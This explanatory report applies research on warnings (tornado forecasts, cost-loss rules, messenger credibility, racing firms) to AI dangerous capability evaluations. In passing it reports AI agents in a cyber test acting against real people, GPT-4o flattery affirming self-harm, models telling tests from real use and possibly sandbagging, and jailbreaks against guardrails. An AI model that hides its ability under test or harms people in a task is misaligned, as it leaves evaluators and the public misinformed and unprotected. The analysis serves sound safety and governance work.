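# How Organizations Respond to Warnings, and What This Predicts About Dangerous Capability Evaluations

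## Warnings and dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies that train the most capable models (known as developers or labs), government institutes and independent groups all run these tests. An alarming result is a warning, meaning a message that harm may come, sent to someone who could prevent or reduce it. A warning lowers the risk only if someone acts on it, so it matters who hears of the result and what makes them respond. AI offers only a few years of cases, but people have warned each other about storms and failing projects for much longer, and much of what researchers know about those warnings is relevant to warnings about AI.

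On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest AISI has built, and AISI did not deliberately include a way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, with no human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of model usage. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) lists several caveats: AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

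AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13. OpenAI released the model later that month and rated it "Critical" for cyber capability on its own scale, a rating that AISI's results supported. On December 1, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations with networks to defend. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and to install security patches within hours.

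### From signal to action

The path from a test to a response has roughly six steps: detection, message, receipt, interpretation, decision and execution. A warning can fail at any of them. These failures are hard to tell apart from the outside because most end with nothing happening.

Dangerous behavior goes undetected when nobody runs the right test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites a case from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations missed that GPT-4o flattered users so heavily that it affirmed some of them in harming themselves. Testing can also stop. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of them took sustained action against real people, and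 that it could resume most of its testing only around October 1.

After an evaluation, someone has to report the finding in a form that others can use. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski, et al., 2025) reviewed what the leading developers had published and found many results too vague to inform policy. Meta publicly described its weapons-related tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which reported no "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors but did not specify whether the model's safeguards were on or off during testing.

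Receipt means that the message reaches someone with the power to act on it. A result can stop at the testing team's manager, or at a friendly official with no say over the release. Some developers build this step into the schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that Anthropic held a 24-hour review before using its Claude Mythos Preview model internally, which included checks on the dangerous capability tests themselves.

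The right people may receive a clear warning and still not believe it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This could mean that Mythos Preview was less dangerous than Anthropic thought, or that people should have been more concerned about GPT-5.5.

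A receiver who believes a warning still has to decide whether to act. The action threshold is the probability of harm above which a decision-maker acts, and it depends on what the decision-maker would have to give up by acting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that a company might escalate a worrying finding and work to fix it, or downplay it to focus on other priorities. Most leading developers have tried to make part of this decision in advance through safety frameworks, which are published policies that specify which test results call for which safeguards.

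A developer's response to a warning can still fail at the last stage, execution, if the safeguards it adds do not hold. One large competition found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use. Even when a developer has responded in good faith, a single jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) may be enough to allow the harm.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

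Whether a danger exists and whether someone warns of it give four possible outcomes. A hit is a warning of a real danger, a false alarm is a warning without a danger, a miss is a danger without a warning, and a correct silence is the absence of both.

Meteorologists have argued about how to score these since 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published his record of tornado predictions for that spring. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, give the totals:

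| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Finley predicted none | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms, here 72 out of 100, or 72%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless occasions that drew a warning, here 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. So the same record looks very good by the false positive rate even though most of its warnings were false alarms. People who receive the warnings experience the false alarm ratio, since they notice the 100 warnings but not the 2,680 harmless occasions that drew none.

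Even specialists confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls*, an article on US weather warnings, gives a false alarm "rate" of 0.76 for tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that about three in four were false alarms. Its authors later published a *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) subtitled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?"

The measures differ because tornadoes are rare. Suppose they had struck on 20% of occasions instead of 1.8%, and Finley had kept the same skill, catching 55% of tornadoes and raising an alarm on 2.6% of the occasions without one. Per 1,000 predictions he would have had about 110 hits and 21 false alarms, for a false alarm ratio of 16%. This implies that most of a good test's alarms will be false while dangerous AI models are rare, and that its false alarm ratio will fall as they become more common.

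A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of a bad test. Finley's 28 hits were about 15 times as many as chance would have produced. Overall accuracy does not help much either. Finley was right more than 96% of the time, but a critic named Gilbert soon pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never predicted a tornado. Ebert and Milne also quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who observed that forecasters of rare, severe events tend to warn more often than the events occur, since most people regard a miss as worse than a false alarm.

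Nobody has a table like Finley's for AI, and one obstacle is deciding what its columns should count. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines the errors by capability. A false negative is a dangerous ability that goes undetected, and a false positive is an overestimate of such an ability. A storm forecaster would count harm instead. If a model can break into hardened networks but no one ever uses it to do so, a warning about that ability would be a hit by the capability standard and a false alarm by the harm standard.

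### What the tests measure

Dangerous capability evaluations test for knowledge useful in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for skills such as deception, manipulation and AI research. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes combining such measurements into one profile, traces the approach to a framework for extreme risks by Shevlane and colleagues. Phuong and colleagues turned that framework into working tests of hacking, self-proliferation and self-reasoning.

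Developers test their own models and report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. Institutes such as AISI and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test models. Charnock and colleagues found that these outside testers can often query a model but cannot inspect its internal workings, and that they get days with it rather than weeks. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bowen and colleagues added in 2025 that outside testers mostly saw models with the safeguards on, though AISI's work on Zero Energy shows that this is no longer always the case.

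These evaluations typically report a success rate under stated conditions. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, AISI reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. Readers of such a report still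 have to estimate the probability of harm themselves, because the success rate alone does not give it.

For biology, testers also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and without it.

Tests can err in both directions, but a success is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a failure is that it lacks one. Breaking into a network shows that a model can break into at least that kind of network, whereas a model that fails may only have lacked the right prompt or tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that performance depends so heavily on the prompt and the examples that it is hard to prove a system *cannot* do a dangerous task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* accordingly treats the worst behaviour found in testing as a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible.

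Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and weak elicitation is the most common reason for a low score. AISI caps its standard cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and gives the model only simple supporting software. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI says that this understates what models can do, and that it keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over time. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Scores can also change between versions of the same model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10. There was no new product launch to prompt a retest, so a developer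 relying on the earlier score would have missed this jump in ability.

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. A model that can tell tests from real use could in principle sandbag, which means underperforming on purpose.

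It is less clear whether models act on the distinction. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was unsafe in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. But the study found that such suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes overall, and in one episode the model guessed that it was in a test and still carried out the hazardous instruction. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation. These figures concern how models behave, and none shows a model hiding its skill at hacking or biology, so weak elicitation is the better-documented problem for dangerous capability tests.

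Evaluations also sometimes overstate a model's capabilities. A model may have seen the test questions in training, or may exploit a quirk of the test without having the underlying skill. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) raises this problem about standard benchmarks. The head start in Zero Energy is a small example of overstatement.

### How a finding differs from a storm warning

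Unlike a weather service, which warns other people, a developer often warns itself. Its staff run the test, write up the result and advise the executives who decide on the release. If the staff misjudge or soften the finding, people outside the company may not know there was anything to warn about. Outside testers reduce this problem but don't remove it, since they depend on the developer for access to the model before a release. When a developer does go public, its audience has to decide how far to trust a company describing the power of its own product, a difficulty Anthropic ran into with Mythos Preview.

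A developer also loses more by acting on a warning than a family that spends an evening sheltering from a tornado that never arrives. Delaying a model, or restricting who can use it, reduces the developer's revenue and lets competitors move ahead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that risk assessments now determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars, at a time when revenue from the most advanced models has grown by more than 400% in a year. An alarming finding can also lead governments to impose restrictions, as with the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These consequences raise the action threshold and give the people who must interpret the evidence a reason to prefer the milder reading.

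The other difference is that a developer who acts on a warning may never learn whether it was correct. Taking shelter doesn't affect whether a tornado touches down, so Finley could fill in his table. If a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, no one may have tried to attack, or the model may never have been as dangerous as the test suggested. The outcome looks the same in each case, so people can remember a true warning as a false alarm because the response to it succeeded.

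Events since June 2026 show how hard it can be to judge whether a warning was right. That month the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the US and the UK, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but there was no comparable rise in attacks. This could have meant that the warning was a false alarm or that the patches had worked. Two months later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and it is debatable whether this is the transformation the alliance warned of.

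Developers and testers can recover some of the missing feedback by repeating a test with better elicitation, or by comparing the same model with and without its safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues recommend. This would show whether the capability was real and how well the safeguards hold up under attack, but not how many people would have used the model to do harm if the developer had released it without safeguards.

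## Theories of when a warning leads to action

### The cost-loss rule

Since at least 1922, meteorologists have used a simple rule to decide whether a danger is likely enough to justify the cost of acting. Let p be the probability of harm, C the cost of protection, and L the loss that protection would avoid. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L if the harm comes and nothing if it doesn't, or pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average whenever pL exceeds C, which is the same as

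p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) calculates it for Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who leave their work for an hour together lose about $60, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total, so the threshold is $60/$600, or 10%. If the boy cries wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, as many as 90% of his alarms could be false. The villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

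The same calculation applies to a developer deciding whether to delay a model. Suppose, using invented figures, that delay costs $500 million and prevents all the harm the model would do. If the model is dangerous, releasing it would cost the developer $1 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and society as a whole $50 billion. The developer's threshold for delaying is then a 50% probability that the model is dangerous, while society's is 1%.

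Suppose an evaluation flags 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10% of harmless ones, and 5% of all models are dangerous (the base rate). Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the evaluation flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. So 40 of the 135 flagged models are dangerous, or about 30%. Society would delay a flagged model, since its expected loss from release is 30% of $50 billion, far more than the $500 million cost of delay. Given the same evidence, the developer would release it, since it stands to lose only $1 billion, and 30% of that is $300 million.

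With these figures, though, a clean result would still leave a danger of 1.2%, so society would delay the model and the developer would release it whatever the test found. The result matters only to someone whose threshold for delay lies between 1.2% and 30%. At this cost of delay, that is someone who could lose between about $1.7 billion and $43 billion. A law that made the developer liable for another billion dollars would bring it into that range.

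Society's threshold may also be too low in this example, because delay deprives the public of benefits as well as the developer of revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours slowing down but also stresses what people lose by not having the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a delay cost society $5 billion in lost benefits, society's threshold would rise to 10%. It would then release an untested model, which has a 5% risk, and hold back one that had set off the alarm.

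### How far to trust the tester

The 30% figure assumes that the receiver knows how often the test is wrong. In practice a tester states how accurate its test is, and the receiver has to decide whether to believe that too. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show how a rational person would handle this. The receiver acts as if the test were a blend of two, the test as stated and a less flattering alternative, with likelihoods

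τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

where σ is how likely the signal is under the stated test, ρ is how likely it is under the alternative, and τ is the receiver's trust in the stated version.

Suppose the tester states a false positive rate of 10%, but the receiver thinks it equally likely that the true rate is 60%. The average of the two rates is 35%. Out of 1,000 models, there would then be 40 true alarms and about 330 false ones, so an alarm would imply an 11% chance that the model is dangerous. That is almost two thirds lower than if the receiver trusted the stated rate, even though the tester has made no known mistakes.

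Then the tester raises two alarms that turn out to be false. A tester with a 10% rate would flag two harmless models in a row 1% of the time, and one with a 60% rate would do so 36% of the time. The receiver is now 97% sure that the tester has the higher rate, and a third alarm implies only a 7% chance that the model is dangerous. A society with a threshold of 10% would have delayed the model if this had been the first alarm, but now it releases it. The first false alarm causes most of this drop, lowering the figure to 7.4% by itself. Further false alarms can't push it below 6.6%, because even a test with a 60% false positive rate flags dangerous models more often than harmless ones.

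A tester can regain trust by staying quiet about harmless models. In this example, correctly staying quiet two or three times makes up for one false alarm. But a receiver who notices only the alarms will trust the tester less than its record deserves.

An alarm can reduce trust in the tester even before anyone knows whether it was right. In Noor and Yang's example, a work acquaintance sends an email asking for money, and the request is so unlikely that the reader suspects a scam. In the same way, the first alarm raises the receiver's belief in the 60% rate from 50% to 82%, because a careless tester raises far more alarms. If the receiver had initially thought that half of all models were dangerous, that belief would have risen only to 61%. Two people can therefore disagree more about the tester after hearing the same alarm, without either reasoning badly. Noor and Yang show that a form of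 confirmation bias arises in this way. They also cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust the stated accuracy of their information.

If false alarms reduce trust, it might be better to warn less often. A higher threshold for warning means fewer false alarms but also less time to respond. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) models this trade-off, accounting for the quality of the signal, people's memory of earlier alerts, and the time a warning leaves them to respond. In one case studied by Roulston and Smith, users should act when the probability of the event reaches 1%, but they comply less the more often warnings are false. About 40% of users comply if the forecaster warns at 1%. If the forecaster waits until 30%, 79% comply and average costs fall by more than half.

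That result depends on confident forecasts being common and on false alarms putting users off only moderately. Where confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith found that raising the warning threshold saves less than 5%. Dangers from AI have usually been rare so far, so testers would probably gain little by holding back weaker warnings. They can also avoid the problem by reporting a probability, which lets each receiver apply their own threshold. Roulston and Smith had to assume how strongly real people react to false alarms.

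### Messengers who gain from alarm or from silence

So far the tester has been honest, though perhaps careless. Source credibility, meaning how expert and honest the receiver thinks the messenger is, also depends on what the messenger has to gain. Suppose the receiver knows how the messenger reports results from the original test, which has a 10% false positive rate. A messenger who gains from alarm reports every alarming result and also reports half of the clean results as alarming. A messenger who gains from silence hides half of the alarming results.

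| Messenger | Danger after an alarm | Danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30% | 1.2% |
| Gains from alarm | 8% | 1.2% |
| Gains from silence | 30% | 3.2% |

A messenger who speaks against their own interest is as believable as an honest one, whether they profit from silence and raise an alarm or profit from alarm and say there is no danger. This idea comes from a 1985 model by Calvert. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applies it to foreign policy, arguing that leaders can learn more from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation than from a neutral adviser's.

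AI developers' warnings are hard to interpret because developers could be biased in either direction. A developer might stay silent to protect a release date or raise an alarm to advertise a powerful product, which is roughly what sceptics accused Anthropic of doing when it announced Mythos Preview. A receiver who finds the two motives equally likely would put the probability of danger at 10% after an alarm and 2.6% after an all-clear. Not knowing the developer's motive therefore weakens its alarm about as much as not knowing how accurate its test is.

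Messengers can also mislead by being vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a different outcome. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Meta's one-sentence report that Llama 3.1 gave no "meaningful uplift" fits this pattern, though a company might also write briefly because it has little to report or fears helping attackers.

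A messenger's good record makes a warning more credible, up to a point. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows why people benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate information, and that they can also benefit from later using that reputation to mislead. A developer has the most to gain from misleading people when a great deal of money depends on one release. Disclosing the messenger's interests only partly solves this problem. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, decision-makers partly discounted recommendations from experts with known incentives, and disclosure improved communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice.

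### From hearing a warning to acting on it

These models assume that the receiver hears the warning, calculates what to do and acts at once. People facing floods, hurricanes and chemical leaks take longer. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on decades of disaster research to describe the stages they go through.

People have to receive a warning, pay attention to it and understand it before they can decide what to do. In Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast tornado warnings, but residents who listened to Spanish-language stations missed them. People then form beliefs about the threat, the available protective actions and the other people involved, including how expert and trustworthy those people are and whose job it is to provide protection. After that, they work through five questions, which are adapted below for a developer because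 Lindell and Perry wrote about households.

| Stage | A household asks | A developer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | Did the model really do this, or is the test at fault? |
| Risk assessment | Do we need to protect ourselves? | Would releasing it lead to serious harm? |
| Protective action search | What could we do? | Could we add safeguards, limit access or delay? |
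| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | Which of these would work, and at what cost? |
| Protective action implementation | Do we have to do it now? | Does it have to happen before release? |

People who can't answer one of these questions with a clear yes or no look for more information. They work out what they need to know, where to find it and whether they need it immediately. They usually check with a different source through a different channel, then return to the question. Lindell and Perry report that people who confirm a warning are more likely to follow it eventually, but that confirming it takes time. A vague or contradictory warning can keep people checking until it is too late to act. An extremely credible or powerful source can sometimes get people to leave at once, without working through the questions, checking the warning or hearing an explanation.

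How long people spend checking a warning depends on how much time they think they have. Many wait until the last minute to leave before a hurricane, forgetting that bad weather and traffic will slow them down. Delay is worse when there is no deadline. Someone who hears of a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years has no set day by which to bolt the house to its foundation, and may only check the news occasionally until the earthquake happens. A warning that a model might help someone build a weapon also doesn't say when the harm will occur, but the release date gives the developer a deadline.

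People also can't check some warnings for themselves. They can see a funnel cloud after a tornado warning, but they can't see or hear radiation or some toxic chemicals. A dangerous capability is closer to radiation, because people outside the company can't observe it directly. They have to ask another tester, who may not have access to the model.

Checking is often rational. The developer with a 50% threshold and a 30% estimated probability of danger could run a second test of the same quality. Another alarm would raise the probability to 77%, and a clean result would lower it to 9%, so the second test could change a decision that the first could not. This works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, and rerunning the same test would mostly repeat its flaws.

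*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models the choice between warning now and waiting for more signals. In each period, an intelligence analyst updates the probability of an attack, projects how the crisis might develop, and weighs the downsides of an alert against the harm of warning too late for the response to work. The paper applies this model to Pearl Harbor, where analysts misread an important signal, the Japanese fleet's radio silence. No single attack was very likely, but the consequences could have justified an earlier alert.

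In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, each alert level corresponds to a response that planners have already worked out, so they search for options and compare them before the crisis begins. A developer can do the same with a pre-agreed trigger, a rule that ties a measured signal to a specified action. However, Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst and the decision-maker want the same things, which may not be true of a safety team and the executives it reports to.

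### When rivals will not stop

Disaster researchers have found that seeing neighbours pack their cars also encourages people to leave. A developer watches its rivals, and if they carry on as normal, it has reasons to do the same even if it believes the warning.

In the cost-loss rule, L is only the loss that acting would avoid. Suppose half of the developer's $1 billion loss would come from an industry-wide crackdown, and a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model that would bring on the crackdown anyway. Delay then avoids only $500 million, which is also what it costs, so the threshold rises to 100%. If customers also leave for the rival, the threshold goes above 100%, and the developer would release the model even if it were certain of the danger. But if the rival agreed to stop as well, no customers would leave. If a joint delay costs each developer $200 million and avoids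 the full $1 billion, the threshold falls to 20%, and the same alarm, at 30%, would be enough to justify delay.

Competition affects well-meaning developers too. If a rival's model would do 90% of the harm anyway, a developer that cared about society's full $50 billion loss would prevent only $5 billion of it by holding back. Its threshold for acting would rise from 1% to 10%. This is still below 30%, so the developer would act, but with much less room for doubt about the test.

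Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the leading model gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. Racing together makes profits grow faster, and keeping pace with safety gives up some of that growth. The two firms are better off pacing together when

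λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the constant risk of disaster that would give racing from the safety line the same value as the model's changing risk does, g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, and α − β is the growth rate of profits when both firms race. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, λ has to reach 5% a year.

Two firms may keep racing even when both would be better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of these two outcomes, only racing is stable at low risk and only pacing is stable at high risk. At intermediate risk, either can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This suggests that a warning could fail even if both firms believed it, either because the risk was still too low to change their incentives or because each expected the other to keep racing. At intermediate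 risk, a public warning might do more than a private one, because each firm would know that the other had heard it.

Firms are more tempted to break an informal truce if they can hide their internal models until release, because one of them can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Outsiders who test internal models and publish the results would therefore inform the public and also help firms trust each other.

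Experimental evidence also suggests that rivals affect safety choices more than the size of the risk does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice added to the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either.

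The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers ran the analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and a short game is very different from running an AI company. But the finding about falling behind agrees with *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states racing towards superintelligence. In that model, the leader has room to pause, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners.

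In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers stop together. When one developer's model fails a dangerous capability evaluation, that developer would pause work on it and on similar models. The other developers would be told and would do the same until they had safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that it is hard to decide which results should trigger a pause, because pausing is so disruptive that it should be rare, but failing to pause for a dangerous model would defeat the purpose. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law, and a voluntary scheme would depend on goodwill.

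*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This fits the theory, since it is easier to call for restraint when rivals are doing the same. But an endorsement requires little of a lab, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) pointed out that putting it into practice would be harder. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation alongside steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Legislation could bind rivals as well, and so remove the strongest commercial reason for ignoring a warning.

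### Five predictions

These theories lead to five predictions about warnings in general, which should also hold for dangerous capability evaluations.

1. False alarms weaken the response to later warnings. This cry-wolf effect follows from theory if receivers are unsure how accurate the tester is and find out that earlier alarms were false. Receivers who already knew the error rate would have no reason to react. Theory can't say how large the effect is, and it could be too small to matter in practice.

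2. The messenger's standing and interests matter alongside the evidence. This also follows from theory, and the effect can be large: in the examples above, doubts about the messenger cut a danger of 30% to around 10%. Data are needed to show whether people discount by the right amount, and whether they notice when a messenger is speaking against their own interest.

3. People read harmless outcomes as evidence of safety. A careful reasoner would do this too, but only slightly, so theory alone doesn't predict the mistake. Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, describes a likely case. In 1990 she and a colleague put the risk of losing a space shuttle because of its heat tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought this too high, since later flights had lost no tiles, and a contractor lowered it to 1 in 3,000 by counting lost tiles instead of weakly bonded ones.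 After two more tiles came off, the estimate went back to about 1 in 1,000. Sixty-eight flights without a tile accident would have had a 93% chance at the higher risk and a 98% chance at the lower one, so a clean record could hardly tell them apart.

4. People take cheap, reversible and pre-specified actions sooner. A lower cost means a lower threshold, and an action that can be undone costs less if the warning proves false, so these two parts follow from theory. The evidence from households is weaker than one might expect. Lindell and Perry found only small and statistically insignificant links between the cost of a precaution and whether people took it, perhaps because the precautions in those studies were all fairly cheap. The benefit of specifying an action in advance needs data most of all, because a written rule saves time but doesn't change the cost-loss sum unless breaking it has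 a price.

5. Those who pay for action demand more proof than those exposed to the harm. This is arithmetic. Starting from a base rate of 5%, a developer with a threshold of 50% needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless, and an alarm from the test in the example is only 8 times as likely. People with a threshold of 1% would want a delay before seeing any evidence at all. Whether real developers behave this way is a question for data, because conscience, reputation and the fear of regulation can all make them count losses that would otherwise fall on others.

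## Experiments on false alarms, near misses and messengers

Experiments can test the first three predictions by describing the same danger to several groups and changing only the record of false alarms, the outcome of an earlier risk, or the person who brings the warning. Most of the relevant experiments are about weather, space missions and software projects, so applying their results to AI developers takes some inference.

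### False alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by repeatedly threatening people with something unpleasant and then cancelling the threat. His 1984 book, *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*, argued that each cancelled threat makes the next warning less credible. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre, still cites it. The cry-wolf effect does the most damage when people have to pay for protection, but researchers did not test this for weather warnings in a controlled experiment until three decades after the book.

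LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to run a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in virtual money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Every night the students saw a temperature forecast, and most also saw advice from a computerised aid on whether to salt. Half of those with the aid were also told the probability of freezing. Students won $3 in cash if they ended with as much money as they would have had by following the aid's advice, plus $1 for each further $5,000. The analysis covered 354 of the 388 students recruited, excluding those who seemed not to take the task seriously or who salted every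 night.

The researchers varied the number of false alarms by changing how likely freezing had to be before the aid advised salting. There was a freeze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Aid advised salting at | Times it advised salting | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
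| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

The 10% aid was the most alarmist and did worst. Students who had it made the choice it advised only 5% more often than students with no aid, compared with 16% more often for the 20% aid. They also trusted the forecasts less, rating them 2.3 instead of 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 6. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes LeClerc and Joslyn's conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

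The students with the 10% aid also lost more money, but this is weaker evidence of a cry-wolf effect. The 10% aid recommended salting on nights when salting wasn't worth the money, so following it perfectly would have cost about $43 a night more than following the 20% aid. The students' actual results differed by about $37, and they could have lost that much by following the aid's bad advice without trusting it any less.

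Raising the aid's threshold so that it warned less often helped only up to a point. Among students who saw no probabilities, raising it from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or money, though it tripled the number of missed freezes. At 40%, students trusted the forecasts slightly more than at any other level, but they followed the aid no more than if they had never seen it. LeClerc suggests that the misses had begun to discourage them from following it. The false alarm ratios ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a system whose alarms were false 10% or 95% of the time.

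Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested a wider range on 2,000 adults in the UK. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season was extreme. They saw a forecast probability, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and said how much they would pay for full protection. They then learned whether the season had been extreme. At the end, the computer picked one season to pay out and drew a random price for protection, which participants bought if they had offered at least that much. This gave them a reason to state what protection was worth to them.

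For the first nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts, and about a quarter of its warnings were false. A second group got forecasts that exaggerated the risk, and more than half of its warnings were false. A third got forecasts that often missed extreme seasons. In the tenth season everyone got an accurate forecast, and the researchers compared what people offered.

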